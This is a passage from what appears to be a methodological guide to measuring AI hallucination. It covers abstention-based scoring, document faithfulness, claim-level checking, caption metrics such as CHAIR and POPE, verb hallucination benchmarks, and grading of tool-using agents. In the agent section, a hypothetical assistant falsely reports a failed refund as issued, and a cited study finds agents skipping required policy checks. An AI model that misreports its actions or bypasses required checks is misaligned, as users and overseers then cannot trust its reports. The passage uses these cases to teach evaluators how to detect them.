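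The worry about evasiveness is more serious. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that abstained on every question would score zero on their index, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. They reply that this is rare, because the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions and the next one 65%. But the developers of those models weren't yet trying to do well on this test, so this is weak reassurance about later models. The index now discourages blanket abstention more than it did at launch, because a score of zero would be far from the top.

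A model can still get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions. On an earlier list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which, as its name suggests, has only about a billion parameters. Jackson and colleagues meant the questions to be answerable only by experts, so a model that small can't have answered many correctly and must have declined nearly all the rest. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate among current models, 4%, but is not in the top three on the index. By the same arithmetic as before, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

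Artificial Analysis no longer uses the net score in its overall Intelligence Index. According to the company, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that abstained on every question would earn the full 5% for not hallucinating. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also earn 5%, all of it for accuracy. It seems odd to treat these as equally good.

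A better fix is to penalize abstentions as well. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, X scores 40 and Y scores 55. If each abstention loses c points, Y's score falls to 55 − 35c, and the models tie when c is about 0.43. The harm from an unanswered question depends on the use. Someone asking for the capital of a country loses a few seconds when the assistant declines. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may lose little if the assistant refers them to a pharmacist, but could be harmed if it is the middle of the night and they take both anyway.

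The choice of questions also affects how often a model declines to answer. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about invented works of art and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that a model's training data included traces of a real but obscure painting, which gives the model some chance of guessing right. A test that uses only made-up names would therefore overstate how reliably a model abstains when it can't answer correctly.

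### Answers from a supplied document

When a user supplies a document, the grader checks whether the document supports each claim in the answer. A true claim can fail this check. Suppose a user supplies a lease that requires two months' notice from the tenant, and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The assistant answers, "Two months, and the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days." Local law may well set that deadline, but the second claim is unsupported if the lease doesn't mention it. Because the user asked about the lease, they will probably assume both claims come from it.

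A false statement can also pass a check against a source document. If a lease gives the wrong address for the building and the assistant repeats it, the answer matches the lease. The check measures faithfulness to the document, so an evaluator who also cares whether the document is right needs a second check against the facts.

The grader needs rules for a few common cases. A total that follows from figures in the document should count as supported, even if the total isn't in the document. Harmless background, such as the fact that Paris is in France, is more of a judgement call. The evaluator also has to decide how to score omissions, because an answer can leave out an exception that changes its meaning even when all its claims are supported. If the document doesn't contain the answer, a reply that says so is correct and shouldn't count as an abstention. The test should include some questions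 whose answers aren't in the document.

In a current legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, models read case files and write memos, summaries and other documents for 120 private tasks. One model lists possible hallucinations in each document: contradictions of the case files, content attributed to files that don't contain it, and specific claims about the case that have no basis in the record. A second model then tries to dismiss each item. If any material hallucination remains on the list, the task scores zero, however good the rest of the work is.

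This check does not cover citations of case law and statutes, so a memo could misstate the law and still pass. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this limit. The company scores abandoned and unreadable submissions as zero on the main measure but excludes them when it counts hallucinations per task, so a model that abandons hard tasks could look more faithful than one that finishes them.

Fan and colleagues object to using this type of test to measure hallucination because, they argue, the results also depend on whether a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text. In the lease example, the assistant may have known the law and added it to be helpful, which is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of what the model knows. The distinction matters little to the user with the lease, because either way the answer attributes something to the document that isn't there.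 The evaluator therefore counts all 12 of the assistant's wrong answers from documents.

### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single grade loses too much. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, helped to establish the method of splitting an answer into claims and checking each. The steps are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that the assistant writes:

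*Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and was the most inspiring scientist of her age. She discovered radium in 1911.*

The grader first splits an answer about Marie Curie into claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won a Nobel Prize in physics, that she won one in chemistry, and that she discovered radium in 1911. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie". The grader discards "the most inspiring scientist of her age" because it is an opinion, then searches for evidence on each remaining claim and judges whether it is true. The first four claims are true. The last is false because she discovered radium in 1898 and won the chemistry prize in 1911. The error rate is therefore 20%.

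Someone else might split the last sentence into two claims, that Curie discovered radium and that the discovery was in 1911. The rate would then be one in six, or about 17%, for the same text. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only if their answers are split into claims by the same procedure.

The retrieval step has changed most since 2023. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), released in 2024 with a test called LongFact, became the usual tool. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the short snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write another query. After five rounds it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues find that this works well for facts in encyclopaedias but badly for details deep inside a paper, because the snippet may not include the relevant passage. SAFE can then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because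 a snippet is ambiguous. Their own system opens the full page or PDF and stops searching once a model judges that it has enough evidence. The section on checking such graders covers how often they are wrong.

When a search finds no evidence for or against a claim, the evaluator should record the claim as unsupported, not as a factual error. Counting unsupported claims as errors would make a model that writes about obscure subjects look as if it were making things up.

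A model can lower its error rate by writing less or by sticking to safe claims such as "Marie Curie was a scientist". Many tests therefore also measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Fan and colleagues instead check five randomly chosen claims from each response. This stops long responses from dominating the total, but a model that writes vaguely still has an advantage.

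For the assistant's medication questions, which the evaluator scores by response, the claim-by-claim check is only an intermediate step.

### HalluHard

The best models now make few factual errors in long answers on familiar subjects. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact for the GPT-5 family, even without web browsing. They built HalluHard to be harder, with 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding, for a total of 950. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

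In the first three domains, a claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist, is cited with the wrong details, or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so they are checked for invented software packages, imports and functions, and the rate is the share of whole responses with at least one.

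| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These were among the strongest models when the paper appeared in February 2026, and their successors may do better. The averages combine three per-claim rates with one per-response rate, so they are useful for ranking models but don't estimate how often any particular kind of error occurs. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each domain other than coding.

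A true claim with a bad citation fails the test, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. Without web search, a model has to cite from memory, which is difficult. The rate is much higher than the 1% on LongFact partly because this test covers more obscure subjects and partly because the two tests count different things.

Web search helped most with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. It helped less with matching claims to their sources. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. Fan and colleagues blame this partly on research papers being PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. In two cells of the table, the rate rose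 with search, by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate rose with each turn in the domains that required citations, but it fell in coding, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. A test made up of single questions would miss these effects. Models also abstained far more on the short questions about artworks and papers than in these long answers, which suggests that a good score on short questions may not carry over to long answers.

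### Results in system cards

Developers publish their own factuality results, usually with less detail about which responses or claims the error rates are calculated over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measures the share of responses with any factual error and whether the model repeats the error that the user flagged. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings where the model has little time to reason. The company warns that these cases are difficult and that it expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use.

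OpenAI's choice of conversations may favour the new model. Each conversation is in the test because an earlier model got something wrong. If some of those mistakes were Sol's, Sol starts at a disadvantage, because a new model that was equally unreliable overall would make some of its mistakes in other conversations. Users also flag only the errors they notice. The comparison is still informative about known weaknesses, but it probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat.

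The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol, but doesn't say what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of responses with an error in those flagged conversations, ordinary users should see fewer errors. If they are percentages of individual claims, the share of responses with an error could be several times higher. The article adds that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures when the model came out.

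OpenAI's earlier results show how much an error rate can depend on whether it counts claims or responses. According to Aigazine, the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reports a 0.8% rate of incorrect claims, presumably as a share of all claims, and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The second figure is about seven times the first, and either could appear in a headline as the model's hallucination rate.

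Anthropic treats factual accuracy as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card's definition of calibration includes not guessing when confidence is low, and its tests include whether the model resists false premises in a question. Mythos Preview did better than every earlier Claude model on nearly all the honesty measures, but this ranking only compares Anthropic's own models and doesn't show how often a user should expect a false answer. For Claude Opus 5.5, there is a score from outside Anthropic. Artificial Analysis recorded 48 more right answers than wrong ones for every 100 questions asked.

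## Scoring image captions, including the actions they describe

Suppose a photograph shows a man on a beach holding a blue kite. A caption could mention an object that isn't there, such as a dog. It could get a real object's attribute or number wrong, by calling the kite red or describing two kites. It could get a relation wrong, by placing the kite behind the man. It could also describe an action nobody is performing, as Gato's caption about a man biting a kite may have done.

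Evaluators should count action errors separately, because a model that rarely invents objects may still invent actions. Most tests concentrate on objects, and even detailed ones can leave out actions. For example, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested eight kinds of error (existence, shape, colour, orientation, written text, size, position and count), none of which covers what someone is doing.

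A caption can misdescribe an action in several ways. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) gives instructions for writing false descriptions of actions, which graders can also use as a checklist. The instructions include replacing the action ("catching" instead of "throwing"), changing its target or manner, and adding an action that never happened.

### CHAIR

Before 2018, researchers mostly scored captions by their similarity to captions that people had written. This method can favor a caption with an invented object. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One model's caption adds a bench that isn't there and scores 0.87 on CIDEr, a common similarity measure, while another's mentions only the woman and the phone and scores 0.54.

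They proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with the objects in the image. It has two versions, one by object and one by caption:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose 100 captions mention 400 objects, 32 of which are absent from the images. If the 32 errors fall in 25 of the captions, CHAIRi is 32/400, or 8%, and CHAIRs is 25/100, or 25%.

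A program does the counting by looking for words that refer to any of 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. A list of synonyms turns "player" into "person", and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The reference combines the objects that annotators outlined in each image with those that people mentioned in their captions. Using either source alone produces false alarms, because people leave things out of captions, and the outlines include dining tables but not coffee tables, which a caption might reasonably call tables.

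With this method, Rohrbach and colleagues found an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model. Training a model to get a higher CIDEr similarity score often made it hallucinate more, so a developer who tracked only that score would have thought the captions were improving. One model's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of its captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

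CHAIR is still in use, often for much longer text than the one-sentence captions of 2018. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses it to score detailed image descriptions of up to 512 tokens. The wording of the request can change the result a lot. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The average caption grew from 64 words to 91, and the share of captions with an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA also had a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT with the first request but a higher one with the second. Evaluators should therefore use the same request for every model and publish the average caption length.

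A more basic limitation is that CHAIR ignores verbs. "A man is holding a kite" and "A man is biting a kite" both mention a person and a kite. If the photograph contains both, each caption gets a perfect score of zero, even if it also gets the kite's colour or position wrong. Gato's construction site wouldn't count either, because it isn't one of the 80 kinds of object.

### POPE

Li and colleagues proposed avoiding captions altogether and asking the model yes/no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Three questions are about objects in the image and three about absent ones. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

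| Version | Absent objects in the questions | Example for a picture of a laptop and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any object not in the image | A giraffe |
| Popular | The most frequent objects in the whole collection that this image lacks | A person |
| Adversarial | Objects that most often appear with the ones in the image | A computer mouse |

The adversarial version is usually the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original test, answered 88.7% of questions correctly in the random version, 81.4% in the popular one and 74.4% in the adversarial one. One would expect this drop if the model bases its answers partly on what usually appears together.

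Because half of the right answers are "no", a model that says yes to everything gets exactly half of the questions right. MultiModal-GPT did this in the popular and adversarial versions, and two other models said yes at least 95% of the time. POPE's main score, F1, makes this harder to notice:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of objects in the image for which it answers yes. If half the questions are about objects in the image, a model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 is then 66.7%, which looks much better than guessing. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the model answers yes, or give separate error rates for present and absent objects.

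Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR when the wording changes. Across four wordings of each test on LLaVA, the standard deviation was 0.78 points for POPE's F1 and 3.22 for CHAIRi. But LLaVA answered yes to almost every POPE question, so its F1 had to stay close to 66.7% under any wording, and all four scores were between 66.7% and 68.7%. A model with a more balanced mix of answers would have been a better test.

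It is also unclear how well yes/no answers predict what a model writes in a caption. For two models with more balanced answers, their no answers matched their captions well. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects for which it answered no. A yes answer is much less informative, since LLaVA answered yes for nearly any object but didn't mention them all in its captions. POPE's error rate therefore doesn't estimate how often captions are wrong.

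*H-POPE* (2024) uses the same format but adds questions about attributes. Some of these attributes belong to a different object in the same picture. If a photograph shows a red bus and a white car, a question might be whether the car is red.

### Errors in POPE's labels

Both tests depend on COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 POPE images. Where POPE's answer was "yes", the object was absent in 9.3% of cases, and its presence was unclear in another 13.8%. Where the answer was "no", 1.7% of the labels were wrong and 4.3% were unclear. The original annotators had, for example, mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and overlooked people in the background. Some cases were unclear because it was debatable whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

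Most of the mistakes were wrong yes labels, which favoured models that tend to answer yes. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the unclear questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

These labelling mistakes matter more for stronger models. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that can answer a question after one look at an image, and 234 of those quick answers were wrong according to POPE's labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, and another 41 were on questions that RePOPE removes as unclear. The remaining 56, about a quarter, were real mistakes.

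Even with corrected labels, POPE is still too easy for current models. Neuhaus and Hein note that many already answer over 90% of both kinds of question correctly.

### Verb Mirage

In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of yes/no question to test actions. They started with HICO, a collection of photographs whose labels pair a verb with an object. To write a false question for each picture, they kept the object and changed the verb to something else people do to that object. For a photograph of someone holding a cup, they asked the model whether someone is holding a cup and, separately, whether someone is washing one. The cup is there in either case, so recognising it isn't enough to answer correctly.

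The benchmark has about 47,000 such questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for roughly a third of them. The table gives results for seven open models. The third column is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Wrong, out of all questions | Said yes when nobody was doing it | Said no when someone was doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.8% | about 71% | 2.7% |
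| Molmo-7B-D | 40.8% | about 60% | 3.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 37.1% | about 54% | 4.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 27.5% | about 35% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.5% | about 34% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 21.9% | about 26% | 13.0% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 19.1% | about 21% | 14.6% |

Every model was more likely to accept a false action than to reject a true one. A program that always answered "no" would get about a third of the questions wrong, fewer than the first three models got wrong. Even the best model accepted about one in five false actions. Wang and colleagues also report severe verb hallucination in GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Flash, but they tested these two on only 100 random questions. All of these models are now old.

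Other results suggest that the models were relying on objects to guess the verb. In multiple-choice questions, all seven did worse when the options left out the object, for example by giving "eating" without mentioning food. They also tended to accept common verbs that were false and reject rare verbs that were true. One likely reason is the training data, since the image datasets that Wang and colleagues examined had 4 to 10 times as many nouns as verbs.

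Verbs seem to be harder for these models than objects, though it's difficult to say by how much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model, had an F1 of 73.8% on the verb questions and 85.9% on POPE. But F1 depends on the share of correct answers that are "yes". A model that always said yes would get 66.7% on POPE but only about 50% on the verb questions, so part of the gap comes from the different share of "yes" answers.

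The benchmark also relies on HICO's existing labels. If someone is both holding and washing a cup but the annotators recorded only the holding, a model that correctly answers yes to washing is marked wrong. Such omissions would make the models look less accurate than they are. RePOPE found few mistakes among POPE's "no" labels, but listing the objects in a picture is easier than listing everything people are doing with them.

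### Whether fixes for objects also help with verbs

Researchers have developed many ways to make models mention fewer objects that aren't in the image. Wang and colleagues tested six of them on LLaVA-1.5 to see whether they would also reduce false descriptions of actions.

| Method | Yes/no questions answered correctly | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 57.4% |
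| OPERA | 42.5% | 57.3% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| Nullu | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Octopus | 52.1% | 46.6% |
| REVERIE | 40.7% | 37.9% |
| HaloQuest | 70.6% | 55.2% |
| Training on action images | 78.5% | 61.7% |

They conclude that the existing methods don't effectively address verb hallucination. That is fair for five of the six methods, which barely changed the yes/no results or made them much worse. HaloQuest, a partial exception, greatly improved the yes/no results but slightly reduced multiple-choice accuracy, so the model may have learned to answer "no" more often without getting better at recognising actions.

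OPERA works partly by pushing the model to pay more attention to the image. But for questions about false actions, Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 paid more attention to the image when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. If so, increasing that attention wouldn't help, which may explain why OPERA failed.

The last row of the table shows the paper's own fix, which trains the model on 60,000 images with action labels. It got the best results, but some of the improvement may again come from answering "no" more often, because the yes/no training questions had about 19 "no" answers for every "yes". On yes/no questions that didn't name the object, F1 hardly changed, going from 61.8% to 61.6%. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the training worked, because a bias toward "no" can't help there. When the options left out the object, accuracy rose from 51.0%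 to 60.8%.

A developer who reports less "visual hallucination" on CHAIR or POPE has therefore given little evidence about whether the model describes actions correctly. Measuring that requires testing action descriptions directly.

### Later tests of relations and actions

Several benchmarks now test relations between objects. MMRel has about 10,000 yes/no questions on spatial relations, comparisons and actions, according to *ChainMPQ* (2025), and R-Bench has 11,651 items, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025). Spatial relations, comparisons and actions deserve separate scores, because a model that can tell whether a ball is next to a boy may not be able to tell whether he is kicking it.

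Some of the most detailed recent results on actions come from video. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on more than 11,000 short clips. In one test, they cut each clip just before the expected ending, so that a diver, for example, leaves the board but never reaches the water, and asked the model to describe what the person did.

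The share of descriptions that included the missing ending ranged from 5.7% for Tarsier2-7B to 66.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Newer Qwen models did only somewhat better, with 56.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 57.0% for Qwen3-VL.

Diving clips show how this happens. When the clip stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, Qwen3-VL was right 80.4% of the time about whether the diver had entered the water, but only 5.9% of the time when the clip stopped halfway. A description should include only what the video shows, even though someone watching the clip would also expect a splash.

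Chen and colleagues also tested whether models answer yes too easily by asking whether the video shows someone doing the action, and then whether it shows *no one* doing it. A model that answers yes to both gets one right and one wrong, so it averages 50% even if it cannot recognize the action. A consistent model should give opposite answers to the two questions, but on the cut clips MiniCPM-V-4.5 did so only 9.1% of the time.

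Tarsier2's results show why yes/no questions can't replace scoring captions. Tarsier2 answered both versions of the question correctly for only 29.1% of the cut clips, but it mentioned the missing ending in 5.7% of its own descriptions. A question that names an action seems to make a model more likely to accept that the action happened. Likewise, LLaVA-1.5's 71% on Verb Mirage doesn't mean that 71% of its captions would describe a false action.

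Cut clips are designed to mislead, so models should invent fewer endings for ordinary videos. Chen and colleagues didn't test any closed models, and there seem to be no published results on invented actions in captions from the leading ones.

### Scoring a free caption

To measure how often captions are wrong, an evaluator should score captions that the model writes freely. The grader splits each caption into claims, as with long text answers, but also sorts the claims by type (objects, attributes and counts, relations, and actions) before checking each one against the image.

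Say that a photograph shows a woman in a yellow jacket kneeling beside a blue bicycle and pumping up its front tyre. A dog is asleep behind her, and a boy on a bench is eating an apple. The assistant's caption is:

*A woman in a yellow jacket is riding a blue bicycle, and a dog is sleeping in front of her.*

| Type | Claims | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | There is a woman, a jacket, a bicycle and a dog | 0 of 4 |
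| Attributes and counts | The jacket is yellow; the bicycle is blue | 0 of 2 |
| Relations | The woman is wearing the jacket; **the dog is in front of her** | 1 of 2 |
| Actions | **The woman is riding the bicycle**; the dog is sleeping | 1 of 2 |

Two of the ten claims are wrong, so the caption's error rate by claim is 20%. Scored as a whole, the caption is wrong and would be one of the assistant's 45 wrong captions out of 300. Its CHAIR score would be perfect because every object it mentions is in the image.

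The grader needs rules to avoid counting one mistake twice. "Riding" also falsely implies that the woman is on the bicycle, but it makes sense to count this only as a wrong action. If the caption had mentioned a sleeping cat that wasn't in the image, the cat would count as a wrong object, and the grader wouldn't need to check whether it was asleep.

Each type of claim needs its own error rate because objects usually outnumber actions. For example, if a set of captions contains 400 claims about objects, 8 of them wrong, and 50 about actions, 10 of them wrong, the error rate is 2% for objects and 20% for actions, but only 4% overall. The evaluator should also report how many captions describe an action, since a model could avoid errors about actions by listing only objects.

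Scoring whole sentences is quicker but less informative than scoring each detail. In *VidOmni-Bench* (2026), a model labels each sentence of a video caption as faithful or as containing a hallucination. A sentence that mentions a woman's yellow jacket and an imaginary bicycle ride would get a single label covering both details.

Human raters should judge at least the actions. A model can split the caption into claims, but a model that judges the actions may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the caption. Having several models vote may not solve this. When Wang and colleagues combined three models' answers to verb questions that named no object, accuracy was 79.8%, barely higher than the best single model's 79.2%.

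### Counting what the caption leaves out

The caption "A woman and a bicycle" would have no errors despite leaving out details, so the evaluator also needs to measure omissions, as with long text answers. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) measures omitted objects by reporting recall alongside CHAIR.

For the photograph of the woman and the bicycle, annotators could list the main contents before seeing any captions. They might choose seven objects (the woman, bicycle, pump, dog, boy, bench and apple) and three actions (pumping, sleeping and eating).

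| Caption | Wrong claims | Objects mentioned | Actions described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's caption | 2 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| "A woman and a bicycle" | 0 of 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 3 |

The assistant's caption leaves out the boy eating. Its mistake about the pumping is different, because the caption does describe what the woman is doing with the bicycle but gets the action wrong. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, counts this kind of mistake only as a hallucination, not also as an omission, which avoids penalising it twice.

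The list is useful only for measuring omissions, because a caption can correctly mention things that aren't on it, such as the jacket. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), for example, compares video captions with a list of events and counts any event that isn't on the list as a hallucination, so a real event that the annotators missed would count as an error. Checking claims against the image or video avoids this problem.

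*video-SALMONN 2* also adds the omission and hallucination rates to get a total error rate. The total makes it easier to rank models, but it treats omitting an event as being as bad as inventing one. Whether that is right depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research on visually impaired people's reactions to automatic captions, which found that some care more about coverage and others more about correctness. Publishing both rates is better because it lets readers decide how to weigh them. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one benchmark, DREAM-1K, that reports them separately, as precision and recall for events.

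### Actions that a still picture can't settle

A photograph of someone on a staircase may not show whether they are going up or down. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) uses this example to explain why recognising some actions requires tracking movement across the frames of a video. Similarly, a photograph of a man with his hand on a frisbee may not show whether he is throwing or catching it.

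Graders therefore need to label each action as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction for objects. It calls a mistake *intrinsic* if the object is incorrect or definitely absent, and *extrinsic* if the image isn't enough to verify that the object exists.

The assistant's captions count as wrong if they make a claim the image doesn't support, so "She is walking up the stairs" is wrong if she could equally be walking down. The assistant could have avoided this error by writing "She is on the stairs". The evaluator should report claims that the image contradicts separately from claims that can't be verified. If 8 of 50 action claims are contradicted and another 6 can't be verified from the images, the error rate is 28%, but only 16% of the claims are clearly false.

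A reasonable rule is for graders to accept an action if it is clearly the most likely reading of the picture. If they demanded proof of movement, almost every verb would fail. A single photograph of a footballer in mid-stride, for example, doesn't prove that the player is running.

Annotators will sometimes disagree about what is most likely, so each should judge the claims alone before any discussion, and the evaluator should keep all of their votes. If three of five annotators think the man is throwing the frisbee and two think he is catching it, recording only the majority's answer hides how uncertain that answer is. The evaluator can use the majority answers to calculate the error rate and report how many of them would change if one annotator had voted differently.

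Neuhaus and Hein had two people agree on each label and removed the questions that remained unclear. That works for a benchmark because its makers choose the questions. The claims in a free caption come from the model, so if scorers removed the unclear ones, the model could make uncheckable claims without lowering its score.

Annotators sometimes disagree about the meaning of a word. Two annotators may agree that a woman is sitting on a parked motorcycle but disagree about whether she is "riding" it. HICO has separate labels for riding, sitting on and straddling, so the choice affects the score. A written definition can settle this kind of disagreement before grading starts, but it can't settle one about what the image shows, such as which way a frisbee is going.

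## Scoring tasks done with tools or a robot

A model acts as an *agent* when it takes a series of steps that change something outside the conversation, such as a calendar, a database or the position of a robot's arm. Grading an agent requires checking separately whether the system ended up in the right state, whether the agent took acceptable steps to get there, and whether it accurately told the user what it did.

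Suppose a user asks the assistant to cancel a hotel booking and refund £240 to their card. The hotel gives refunds only until two days before arrival, so the assistant should check the date first. It looks up the booking, checks the date, cancels the booking and calls the refund tool, which returns an error. The assistant then writes, "Your booking is cancelled and your refund has been issued," but the database contains a cancelled booking and no refund.

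A grader who read only the conversation would pass this attempt, while one who saw only the database would fail it but couldn't tell it from an attempt in which the assistant admitted the problem. The table compares this attempt with three other ways the task could have gone.

| What happened | Final state | Steps | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund failed and the assistant wrote "refund issued" | Wrong | Ignored an error | False |
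| The refund failed and the assistant told the user | Wrong | Acceptable | True |
| The refund went through, but the assistant never checked the date | Right | Skipped a required check | True |
| The refund went through, but the assistant wrote that it had failed | Right | Acceptable | False |

If the refund failed but the model reports "refund issued", the user will wait for money that isn't coming instead of phoning the hotel. Skipping the date check did no harm here, but a model that keeps skipping it will eventually issue a refund that the hotel doesn't owe.

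The assistant failed 20 of 100 tool tasks, judged only by the final state. The evaluator should publish separate counts of errors in the steps and in the assistant's reports, including how many of the 20 failures the assistant reported as successes.

### Checking the final state

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a widely used, automatically scored test of customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In each task, a simulated customer with hidden instructions talks to the agent, which can read and change records in a database. The people who wrote the task listed the changes a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one those changes would have produced.

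In one task, a customer wants to return something. The agent can look up any records and use any wording in its messages. To pass, it must return the right item from the right order, send the refund to the right payment method, and make no other changes. Its messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64", which answer the customer's questions.

This kind of scoring accepts any route to the right result, which is its main advantage over comparing the agent's steps with a reference solution. It requires each task to have only one correct result and an accurate answer key, but some of τ-bench's keys are wrong (the next section covers these).

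It also gives little information about the steps or the report. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench can also check actions and messages, but the main score excludes these checks for most tasks. *Counsel* (2026), however, describes required confirmations to the customer as part of the grade. Anyone comparing published scores should therefore find out which checks each one includes. Even when the program checks messages, finding "54.04" doesn't show that the rest of the message is true.

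Skipped steps seem to be common among attempts that pass. Cao and colleagues (2026), cited in Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), found that 27–78% of the successes reported on τ-bench involved a procedural violation, such as bypassing a required policy check.

Some tests give partial credit for the final state. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks robot-control programs by the fraction of a task's sub-goals that they complete, and lists full successes separately. Partial credit helps to compare robots that rarely complete a whole task. It would work badly for the hotel booking, because an assistant that cancelled without getting a refund would earn half the credit and leave the user worse off than if it had done nothing.

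### How errors add up over many steps

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, independently of the others, the formula used earlier for claims gives the share of 20-step tasks with at least one error:

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 18%

For 100-step tasks, the share is about 63%. Keeping it to 1% of 20-step tasks would require an error rate of about 0.05% per step.

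Some of those tasks still succeed. An agent that opens the wrong booking can notice the error, go back and finish the job correctly.

Errors are not independent when one mistake leads to others. An agent that picks the wrong booking may go on to cancel it, refund it and describe it to the user. If the 1% is the chance of an error when every earlier step was right, 18% of twenty-step tasks still contain an error, because the later mistakes occur only in tasks that already have one. But if the 1% is an average over all the steps in a log, including those that follow a mistake, fewer tasks are affected. Twenty-step tasks then average 0.2 errors each, so if each affected task has four errors, 5% of tasks are affected.

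The independence assumption also fails when some tasks are harder than others, or when mistakes become more likely as a task goes on. Multiplying the per-step rate therefore gives only a rough forecast, and the evaluator should test whole tasks of the length that users request.

### Errors along a research agent's path

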